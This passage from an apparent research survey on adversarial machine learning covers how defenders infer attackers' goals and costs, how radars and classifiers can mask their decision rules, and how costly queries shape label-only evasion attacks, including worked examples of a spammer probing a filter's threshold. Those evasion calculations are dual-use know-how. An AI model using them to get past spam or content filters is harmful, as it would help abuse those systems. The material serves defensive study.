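Recovery was worse on real data than on synthetic data, where the scores for capability were near-perfect. For a linear model trained on breast-cancer records, the method reconstructed the attacks perfectly, but its recovery score for capability was −11.7. The only real dataset tested with a polynomial model was handwritten digits. There, the method still recovered the objective fairly well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.95, but it scored only 0.19 to 0.49 for capability.

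### Why a wrong attacker can still be useful

Choi and colleagues tested how useful the inferred attackers were by training models to resist them. They compared the gain in robustness with the gain from training against the true attacker. A score of 1 means the inferred attacker was as useful as the true one, and 0 means it was no better than the initial guess.

| What the defender inferred | Model and data | Gain available from knowing the true attacker | Share achieved |
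|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Linear, energy use | 0.14 (R²) | 0.99–1.00 |
| Knowledge | Linear, digits | 0.065 (probability) | 0.95–0.97 |
| Knowledge | Linear, breast cancer | 0.04 (probability) | 0.89–0.99 |
| Knowledge | Polynomial, digits | 0.03 (probability) | 1.00 |
| Objective | Polynomial, digits | 0.02–0.03 (probability) | 0.72–1.05 |

The paper's summary gives the share as about 90–100%, which fits the results for knowledge better than the result for the objective. In the second row, the defender got at least 95% of the available gain even though its recovery score for knowledge was only about 0.1.

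That is possible because training uses only the attacks, not the reasons for them. If two attackers would change every input in the same way, training against either produces the same model. So the bank in the example should double-check stated incomes whichever of the three fraudsters it faces.

The evidence about objectives, the closest counterpart to a cost matrix, is thin. It comes from one dataset, where even perfect knowledge of the objective would have added only two or three percentage points. Still, the attacks themselves were informative, because a defender who received the objective's eigenvalues but saw no attacks achieved only 15–20% of that gain. Choi and colleagues could not judge how useful inferred capabilities were, because knowing the true ones generally added less than two points.

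Attackers that behave identically now may also behave differently once the defender responds. If the bank gives income 60% less weight, the first fraudster switches to faking job history, while the other two keep faking income. A bank that had confused the first fraudster's objective with either of the others' would check the wrong documents.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this problem in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They show that a reward that explains the follower's behaviour can still lead the leader to a poor policy, and that more observations of the same pair of policies may not help. Their leader therefore tries different policies, chosen so that followers with different rewards would respond differently. Its loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number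 of observations, so halving the loss takes four times as many. They tested this on a simulated contest between rangers and poachers. Similarly, the bank could learn which fraudster it faces by changing the weight on income and watching how the fraudster responds.

### Inferring a target from queries

Both methods so far use finished attacks. *AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tried to identify an attacker's target class while the attack was under way. This could show, for example, whom an attacker is trying to impersonate to a face-recognition system.

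They considered attackers who see only the classifier's scores. Such an attacker sends a batch of slightly different copies of an image, uses the scores to estimate which change would make the target class more likely, moves the image a small step in that direction and repeats. The copies in each batch cluster around the current image, so the defender can estimate that image by averaging them. The difference d between two successive estimates shows which way the attacker is moving. For each class k, the defender also knows the direction g_k in which its own model's score for k rises fastest. It then calculates

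d · g_k / ( ‖d‖ ‖g_k‖ )

which is close to 1 when the attacker is moving towards class k. AdvMind turns these values into probabilities, combines them across batches and names a target when one class reaches 60%.

An attacker can mix in fake queries to distort the average, so Pang and colleagues use an average that gives less weight to outliers. They also alter the returned scores slightly, so that the directions for different classes are closer to perpendicular and easier to tell apart. If they altered the scores too much, the attacker might notice that the scores no longer help and stop relying on them.

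They tested AdvMind on two sets of everyday photographs, a set of skin lesions, and a set of faces. Without either refinement, it identified the target before the attack succeeded in about half of the attempts on everyday photographs and about 90% of those on lesions and faces. Fake queries lowered these rates by about 10 and 30 percentage points, respectively. With both refinements, accuracy reached about 75% within three batches of 100 queries in most cases, even when half the queries were fake. Random guessing among the nine wrong classes of the smaller photograph set would be right 11% of the time.

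Attackers can still hide their target by adding fake queries, but this weakens the attack. On that photograph set, when at least 60% of the queries were fake, AdvMind's success rate fell to about 10% and the attack's fell to about zero. Restoring the original number of genuine queries would take 2.5 times as many queries in total (author's calculation). Pang and colleagues put the extra cost of hiding at over 60%. Sending fewer queries also weakens the attack. With 20 queries per batch instead of 200, AdvMind's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about 70%, but the attack's success rate dropped from 40% to 10%.

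AdvMind can't detect an attacker who prepares the attack on a surrogate, as Hartnett and colleagues did in their black-box experiments, because there are no preparatory queries to analyse. Several accounts working together could also defeat it. Against a maxi-min attacker, AdvMind would have no single target to find, because the attacker aims for a tie between classes (author's inference).

### When an attacker cares about the defender's costs

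Even a correctly inferred target may reveal little about the defender's cost matrix, because many attackers don't care what their attacks cost the defender. In the ImageNet study, the attacker's payoff was the defender's average cost, which fits a saboteur's goal but not a spammer's or fraudster's.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer and a filter with separate payoffs. The table shows these payoffs for the filter with the highest penalty for blocking legitimate mail. The last column was added for this report and shows the payoffs of an attacker who gains whatever the filter loses.

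| Outcome | Filter | Spammer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam gets through | −1 | 20 | 1 |
| Filter blocks spam | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Filter blocks a legitimate message | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate message gets through | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The filter's worst mistake is worth nothing to the spammer. The saboteur would ignore spam and try to get legitimate mail blocked.

The filter's costs still matter to the spammer only because they set the threshold. In the table, blocking a legitimate message is 1,001 worse for the filter than letting it through, and letting spam through is 2 worse than blocking it. The filter therefore blocks a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 1,001 to 2, or about 500 to 1. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message were 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 5.5 to 1. Suppose each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the natural logarithm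 of the odds by 0.5. The spammer then needs about nine fewer words per message when the penalty is 1,000 than when it is 10 (author's calculation). The spammer needs to know only the threshold, which the methods for two classes can find.

In one experiment, adding a word cost the spammer 1, so up to 20 words were worth adding. With the penalty of 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A filter given the spammer's payoffs, which it could use to identify innocent-looking messages that might be disguised spam, missed 93. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter given the payoffs missed 164.

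Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter respond to each other repeatedly, and the game never settled. When the spammer added certain innocent words, the filter stopped treating them as innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and they later became useful again. The spammer's payoffs stayed the same while its choice of words kept changing. A defender can predict the next change from the payoffs, but not from the current words alone.

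Other attackers fall between the spammer and the saboteur. A fraudster gains roughly what a bank loses by approving a fraudulent payment, but gains nothing when the bank annoys an honest customer by refusing a payment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) uses payoffs of this kind, in which only the defender bears the cost of false alarms. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), the defender doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces, but has a probability for each type and maximises its average payoff.

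A defender can also estimate a fraudster's payoff from past behaviour. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats fraudsters as experts and looks for the reward that makes their recorded actions most probable. The method assumes that fraudsters are more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. A similar assumption allows observers to infer a language model's reward.

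### When the defender misjudges the attacker

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's payoffs, but admitted that this is unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised one part of this assumption, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs persisted in later work. For example, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a 2011 model by Brückner and Scheffer gives the defender perfect information about the attacker's costs.

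Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, asked what happens if the defender is wrong about the costs of changing each feature, which are different from the costs of misclassification. They studied people, such as loan applicants, who change their own data to get a favourable decision. An applicant makes a change only if it secures the loan and costs less than the loan is worth.

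They prove that even a tiny error can be disastrous. For any two different sets of costs, there are data on which a linear classifier can be perfect if it is built for the right set, but is no better than a coin flip if it is built for the other. These data are a deliberately chosen worst case, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also examined a more ordinary one, in which the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow two bell curves of equal width. Let m be the distance from the centre of each curve to the midpoint between them, and e the defender's error about how far applicants can raise their scores, both in standard deviations. The error rate then rises by

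Φ(m) − ½ [ Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e) ]

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With m = 2, a bank that judges applicants correctly raises its pass mark by the right amount and makes mistakes on 2.3% of them. If it is wrong by one standard deviation, this becomes 8.0%, and if it is wrong by two, 25% (author's calculation).

Errors in estimating the cost of changing a feature matter most when that cost is low. An applicant willing to spend 1 can change a feature by 10 units if each unit costs 0.10, but by 20 if each costs 0.05. The same error of 0.05 hardly matters for a feature that costs 1 per unit (author's example).

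Assuming the worst about applicants doesn't help, because a bank that overestimates how far they can raise their scores sets the pass mark too high and rejects qualified people who can't reach it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead recommend choosing a range of plausible costs and training the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Observed attacks could help narrow that range (author's suggestion).

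In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) trained a spam filter, generated messages that would evade it, added them to the training data and repeated the process until no new ones appeared (*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*). The filter resisted the attacks well even though the defender assumed that the spammer's cost rose exponentially with the size of the change to a message, when it actually rose with the square of the size.

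The two results are compatible, since a defence can work on one set of e-mails and fail on data chosen to defeat it. The settings also differ. Only spammers changed their data in the spam experiment, so the filter didn't have to predict how honest senders would respond. A bank also has to predict how qualified applicants will behave, and its mistakes about them add to its mistakes about other applicants (author's interpretation).

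Li, Vorobeychik and Chen also trained a filter without assuming any payoffs. They used a model of how volunteers in an earlier experiment had rewritten ten spam and phishing messages to get past a filter. The retrained filter was more robust to the volunteers' real messages, which were much less effective than computer-optimised attacks. The test was small, but a description of what the attackers did was enough to improve the filter.

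## How a defender can reveal less, and what probing costs the attacker

A defender who expects attackers to study its decisions can make those decisions less informative. Rounding the scores helps a little, but the labels still reveal as much as before. The defender can also make some decisions slightly worse on purpose, so that anyone who infers the costs from them will get the wrong ones. One group of researchers has developed this idea for radars.

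### Radars that respond slightly wrongly

A cognitive radar adjusts its signal to the target it is tracking. An opponent can fly a target in different ways, record how the radar responds, infer what the radar maximises, and use that knowledge to jam it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied this problem from the opponent's side in *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), and ended by asking how to design "a smart radar that acts dumb".

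The opponent uses the revealed-preference test described earlier, with the radar as the shopper. In each round k, the target's manoeuvre α_k sets how much of the radar's budget it takes to measure each part of the target's motion precisely. The radar then picks the precisions β_k that maximise the utility u(β_k) within that budget, α_k · β_k ≤ 1. After enough rounds, the opponent can construct a set of utility functions that explain all the responses.

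The radar's true utility function always passes this test if the radar responds optimally. Its margin, the slack in the tightest inequality, shows how far it is from failing. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, proposed changing the responses just enough to push the true function to the edge of the set, where an opponent would have little confidence in it. In the fuller version by Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, the radar minimises its total loss of utility,

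Σ_k [ u(β*_k) − u(β_k) ]

subject to its budget and to the constraint

margin(β) ≤ (1 − η) · margin(β*)

Here β* stands for the optimal responses and β for the altered ones. With η = 0 the radar changes nothing, and with η = 1 the true utility function has no margin left. (One passage of the paper reverses this scale, but the formula and the captions agree.)

In simulations with 50 manoeuvres, the radar lost more utility the more it masked. The loss depended on the utility function, and the responses had to change only about a tenth as much when utility was the sum of the squared precisions as when it was the sum of their square roots. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) adapt the method to a decision maker that wants to hide its budget instead of its utility function. The decision maker acts as if its budget were slightly different.

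The opponent may also measure the radar's responses imperfectly and rely on a statistical test. In that case, the radar minimises its lost utility minus λ times the probability that the test rejects its true utility function. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding. The table gives results from *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) for 20 simulated manoeuvres and a test at the 0.05 significance level.

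| λ | Chance that the test rejects the true utility function | Radar's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.050 |

The paper doesn't give the unit of loss. If it is utility, an unmasked radar would get a total of about 23 over the 20 manoeuvres, or about 1.2 for each (author's calculation). A loss of 0.05 would then be 0.2% if it is a total, or 4% if it is an average per manoeuvre. The loss also falls at two points as λ rises, which couldn't happen if the radar always found the best responses. The search algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, so it probably missed some better responses.

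The 93% applies only to the true utility function. The opponent's test rejects utility maximisation only if no utility function fits, so the opponent may still conclude, correctly, that the radar is maximising some utility function, even if the radar has hidden which one (author's inference).

The method also assumes that the radar knows how the opponent draws inferences and that the opponent doesn't suspect masking. Pattanayak and colleagues leave open what happens when the opponent knows about the masking. Such an opponent might look for the true function near the edge of the set instead of the centre (author's inference).

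### Moving a threshold

The masking constraint is easier to judge with two classes, where the utility function reduces to the threshold c. The calculations in this subsection are the author's. As before, a false positive costs c and a miss costs 1 − c.

Suppose the decision threshold c is 0.5, and an observer sees the label "no" at a posterior of 0.46 and "yes" at posteriors of 0.53 and 0.58. The observer concludes that c lies between 0.46 and 0.53. If the defender changes the label at 0.53 to "no", the observer concludes that c lies between 0.53 and 0.58, which excludes the true value. The wrong label adds 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03 to the expected cost of that case.

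However, excluding the true value may mislead the observer only slightly. If the observer sees 1,000 cases whose posteriors are evenly spaced 0.001 apart, changing one label near the threshold still excludes the true value, with almost no loss to the defender, but moves the observer's estimate by only about 0.001. Similarly, a radar that has reduced its margin to zero may have hidden very little if the set of possible utility functions was already small.

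To mislead the observer by a larger amount d, the defender has to move the threshold from c to c + d and change every label in between. If the posteriors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this adds

∫ (q − c) dq = d²/2

to the expected cost, where the integral runs from c to c + d. The number of changed labels is proportional to d, and so is the average cost of changing one, which is why d appears squared. Moving the threshold down by d costs the same. Without any shift, the expected cost is c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 at c = 0.5. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.005 to this, or 4%.

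| True cost ratio (false positive to miss) | True c | Threshold used | Ratio the observer infers | Rise in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 4% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 3% |
| 999 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 8% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 178% |

A defender can hide the size of an extreme cost ratio with only a small increase in its expected cost. In the third row, making the ratio look ten times smaller raises expected cost by 8%. Hiding which error is worse can raise it much more. In the last row, even making the two errors look equally bad nearly triples the defender's expected cost.

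That matters when the attacker wants to cause the error with the higher cost. Suppose the 9 to 1 defender moves its threshold just below 0.5, so that the attacker wrongly concludes that misses are worse. Each input the attacker alters then costs the defender 0.1 instead of 0.9, a reduction of 0.8. But the shift also adds 0.08 to the expected cost of every ordinary input, so it lowers the defender's total cost only if the attacker alters more than about one input for every ten ordinary ones.

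A fixed shift works only while it is secret. From the labels alone, an observer can't tell a shifted threshold from one based on different costs. An observer who knows that the defender always adds 0.1 can subtract it. If the observer knows only that the defender adds or subtracts 0.1, a label change at 0.6 means c is either 0.5 or 0.7.

The defender could instead draw a new threshold for each input, for example anywhere between c − 0.1 and c + 0.1. With c at 0.5, this raises the expected cost by about 1.3%, less than a fixed shift of 0.1 would. But an observer can average out the noise by sending inputs with posteriors evenly spaced from 0.4 to 0.6 and counting the yes labels. If half the labels are yes, the average threshold is 0.5. Locating it to within 0.01 takes about 270 queries, compared with six by binary search without noise.

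Neither method hides the boundary that the classifier uses. If a spam filter with equal costs blocks messages with a spam probability above 0.6, a spammer who finds that threshold can get messages through without knowing that the costs imply 0.5. The shift even helps the spammer, who only has to bring the probability below 0.6 instead of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make the spammer's work harder and mislead an observer by a similar amount, but the filter would block more legitimate mail.

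### Randomising so that knowledge doesn't help

Random thresholds can protect a defender even from an attacker who knows how the defender draws them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* models an attacker who chooses among attacks with different rewards. The attacker keeps the reward even if the defender detects the attack, but incurs a fixed penalty for detection. The defender loses the amount of the reward, gains the amount of any penalty, and incurs a loss for false alarms on honest users.

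Usually a defender with one fixed rule can't be in equilibrium, because the attacker would choose the most rewarding attack that the rule allows, and the defender would then want to change the rule. The paper proves that the defender can restrict itself to thresholds on the attacker's reward. It flags any behaviour that would bring an attacker at least a certain amount, and draws that amount at random. If the possible rewards in increasing order are r_1, r_2 and so on, and detection costs the attacker D, the threshold r_i gets the probability

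(r_i − r_{i−1}) / D

for every reward above the lowest one in the range that the defender randomises over.

Suppose a fraudster can steal $100, $200, $300 or $400 through an app, and detection costs the fraudster $500 in future thefts (the example is the author's). The company sets its threshold at $200, $300 or $400 with 20% probability each, and flags nobody the other 40% of the time.

| Amount stolen | Chance of detection | Fraudster's expected payoff |
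|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | $100 |
| $200 | 20% | $200 − $100 = $100 |
| $300 | 40% | $300 − $200 = $100 |
| $400 | 60% | $400 − $300 = $100 |

Learning these probabilities doesn't help a fraudster, because every amount has the same expected payoff. If the threshold were fixed at $300, a fraudster who found it would always steal $200 and never get caught.

An observer who counts detections would learn mostly about the fraudster. The chance of detection rises by 20 percentage points for each additional $100 because $100 is 20% of $500, and the fraudster already knows both figures. The company's cost of a false alarm affects only where detection begins. Suppose one user in ten is a fraudster and honest users are spread evenly over the four amounts. A false alarm then costs the company about $56 to $74 if detection begins at $200, and about $74 to $111 if it begins at $300.

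Someone who could observe the fraudsters might infer the company's cost of a false alarm more precisely than someone who observed only the company. In equilibrium, fraudsters choose only the more rewarding attacks, and among those they imitate honest users. How often they choose each attack depends on the cost of a false alarm. In this example, if fraudsters steal $300 in 27% of cases, a false alarm costs about $60.

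The model wasn't designed for hiding costs, since it assumes both sides know all the payoffs. It also doesn't suit a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it, because the spammer then gets no reward. Better examples given in the paper are fake news and malicious apps, whose makers profit before the defender catches them.

### What a query costs

All the inference methods based on queries become less attractive if each query has a price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that security systems treat some queries much more harshly than others. When a social network's filter flags an upload as pornography, the network may suspend the account. An upload that the filter accepts costs almost nothing. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

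Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, c_0 is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Earlier research had mostly counted only the total.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives a realistic example of query costs from the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day from one account and suspends the account after roughly five to ten violations. If the attacker needs a new account after ten flags or 2,400 accepted posts, a flagged query costs as much as 240 accepted ones (author's calculation).

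The table applies these prices to published label-only attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues ran the attacks on ImageNet photographs and counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid. The query counts are medians for reaching a fixed level of similarity to the original image. The first four attacks limit the total change to an image, and the last two limit the change to each pixel. The last column is the author's calculation.

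| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at X's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 499 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 | 385 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 153 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump, per pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 | 180 |
| RayS, per pixel | 328 | 244 | 24 |

Classifiers flagged at least half the queries in every attack, because the attacks keep testing inputs near the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions that cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS more than halved the number of flagged queries but needed two to three times as many accepted ones, so the total changed little. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, it cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.2.

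Other versions needed many more accepted queries for each flagged query they avoided. The one based on HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many accepted queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that such attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an accepted one. At X's limits, the attack would use about 170 to 530 accounts instead of 96 (author's calculation).

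Salmani and colleagues make the same objection with their own figures. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million accepted ones would use up 10 accounts on the flagged queries and about 400 on the others. They design attacks for any given price ratio and report improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings. Even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024).

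These studies measure what an attacker needs to find an adversarial example. Their measurements also apply to an attacker who wants to infer costs, since the most informative queries are also close to the boundary. The calculations in the rest of this paragraph are this report's own. Finding one threshold to within 0.01 takes six halving queries, about three of them flagged, so one account is enough under X's limits. Recovering the tumour matrix takes 35 queries, which would use about two accounts if the classifier flagged half of them. At the same rate, the seven million queries needed for a full matrix of a thousand classes would use about 350,000 accounts.

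### Probing again or attacking now

An attacker with a rough estimate of the classifier's costs has to decide whether a better estimate is worth more queries. This report's own analysis of that decision combines the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues with the earlier example of a spammer, in which each added innocent word has a cost of 1 and lowers the log-odds of spam by 0.5.

Suppose the spammer knows only that the filter's threshold lies between odds of 5.5 to 1 and 500 to 1, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. To be sure that every message gets through, the spammer must write for the strictest possible threshold, 5.5 to 1, which wastes about 4.5 words per message on average. One halving query reduces the expected waste to about 2.3 words and the next to 1.1, so each query saves half as much as the one before.

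The expected price of a query doesn't fall in the same way, because each query has about a 50% chance of being flagged. The spammer should therefore stop once the next query would save less, over all planned messages, than half the price of a flag. The table shows how many queries are worth sending, ignoring the small basic cost of each one.

| Messages planned | A flag costs 10 words | A flag costs 100 words | A flag costs 1,000 words |
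|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

If the spammer loses ten times as much from each flag, it makes about three fewer queries, which leaves its estimate with a range about eight times as wide. A spammer with few messages to send is better off using the rough estimate and accepting the wasted words. For a large campaign, probing is worthwhile even if each flag causes a large loss.

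The spammer can lose less by probing with real spam. A message that gets through earns its usual payoff and shows that the threshold is above its score. The spammer could start with heavily disguised messages and use fewer innocent words each time, stopping when the risk of being flagged outweighs the benefit of removing more words.

An attacker who only has to choose between two errors may need just one query. Suppose a saboteur wants to know whether false positives or misses cost the filter's owner more, and can see the filter's own posteriors. If a message with a posterior of 0.5 gets through, c is above 0.5 and false positives are worse. A more precise estimate wouldn't change the choice, so any further flag would be a pure loss. (If costs or base rates are already built into the posteriors, more queries wouldn't solve that problem either.)

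The maxi-min attack is more sensitive to errors, but overestimating the cost of a miss appeared to be safer than underestimating it. If an attacker on the tumour classifier had narrowed that cost to between 8 and 14, using 14 might be better than making more queries when being flagged would do the attacker a lot of harm.

Penalizing flagged queries also makes random thresholds more useful to the defender. Without a penalty, the noise described above only delayed the observer, who needed about 270 queries instead of six. If the defender suspends an account after ten flags, those 270 queries use up about 13 accounts, while six would use less than one. The noise raises the defender's expected cost by 1.3%, plus whatever the defender loses by suspending honest users whose inputs fall near the threshold.
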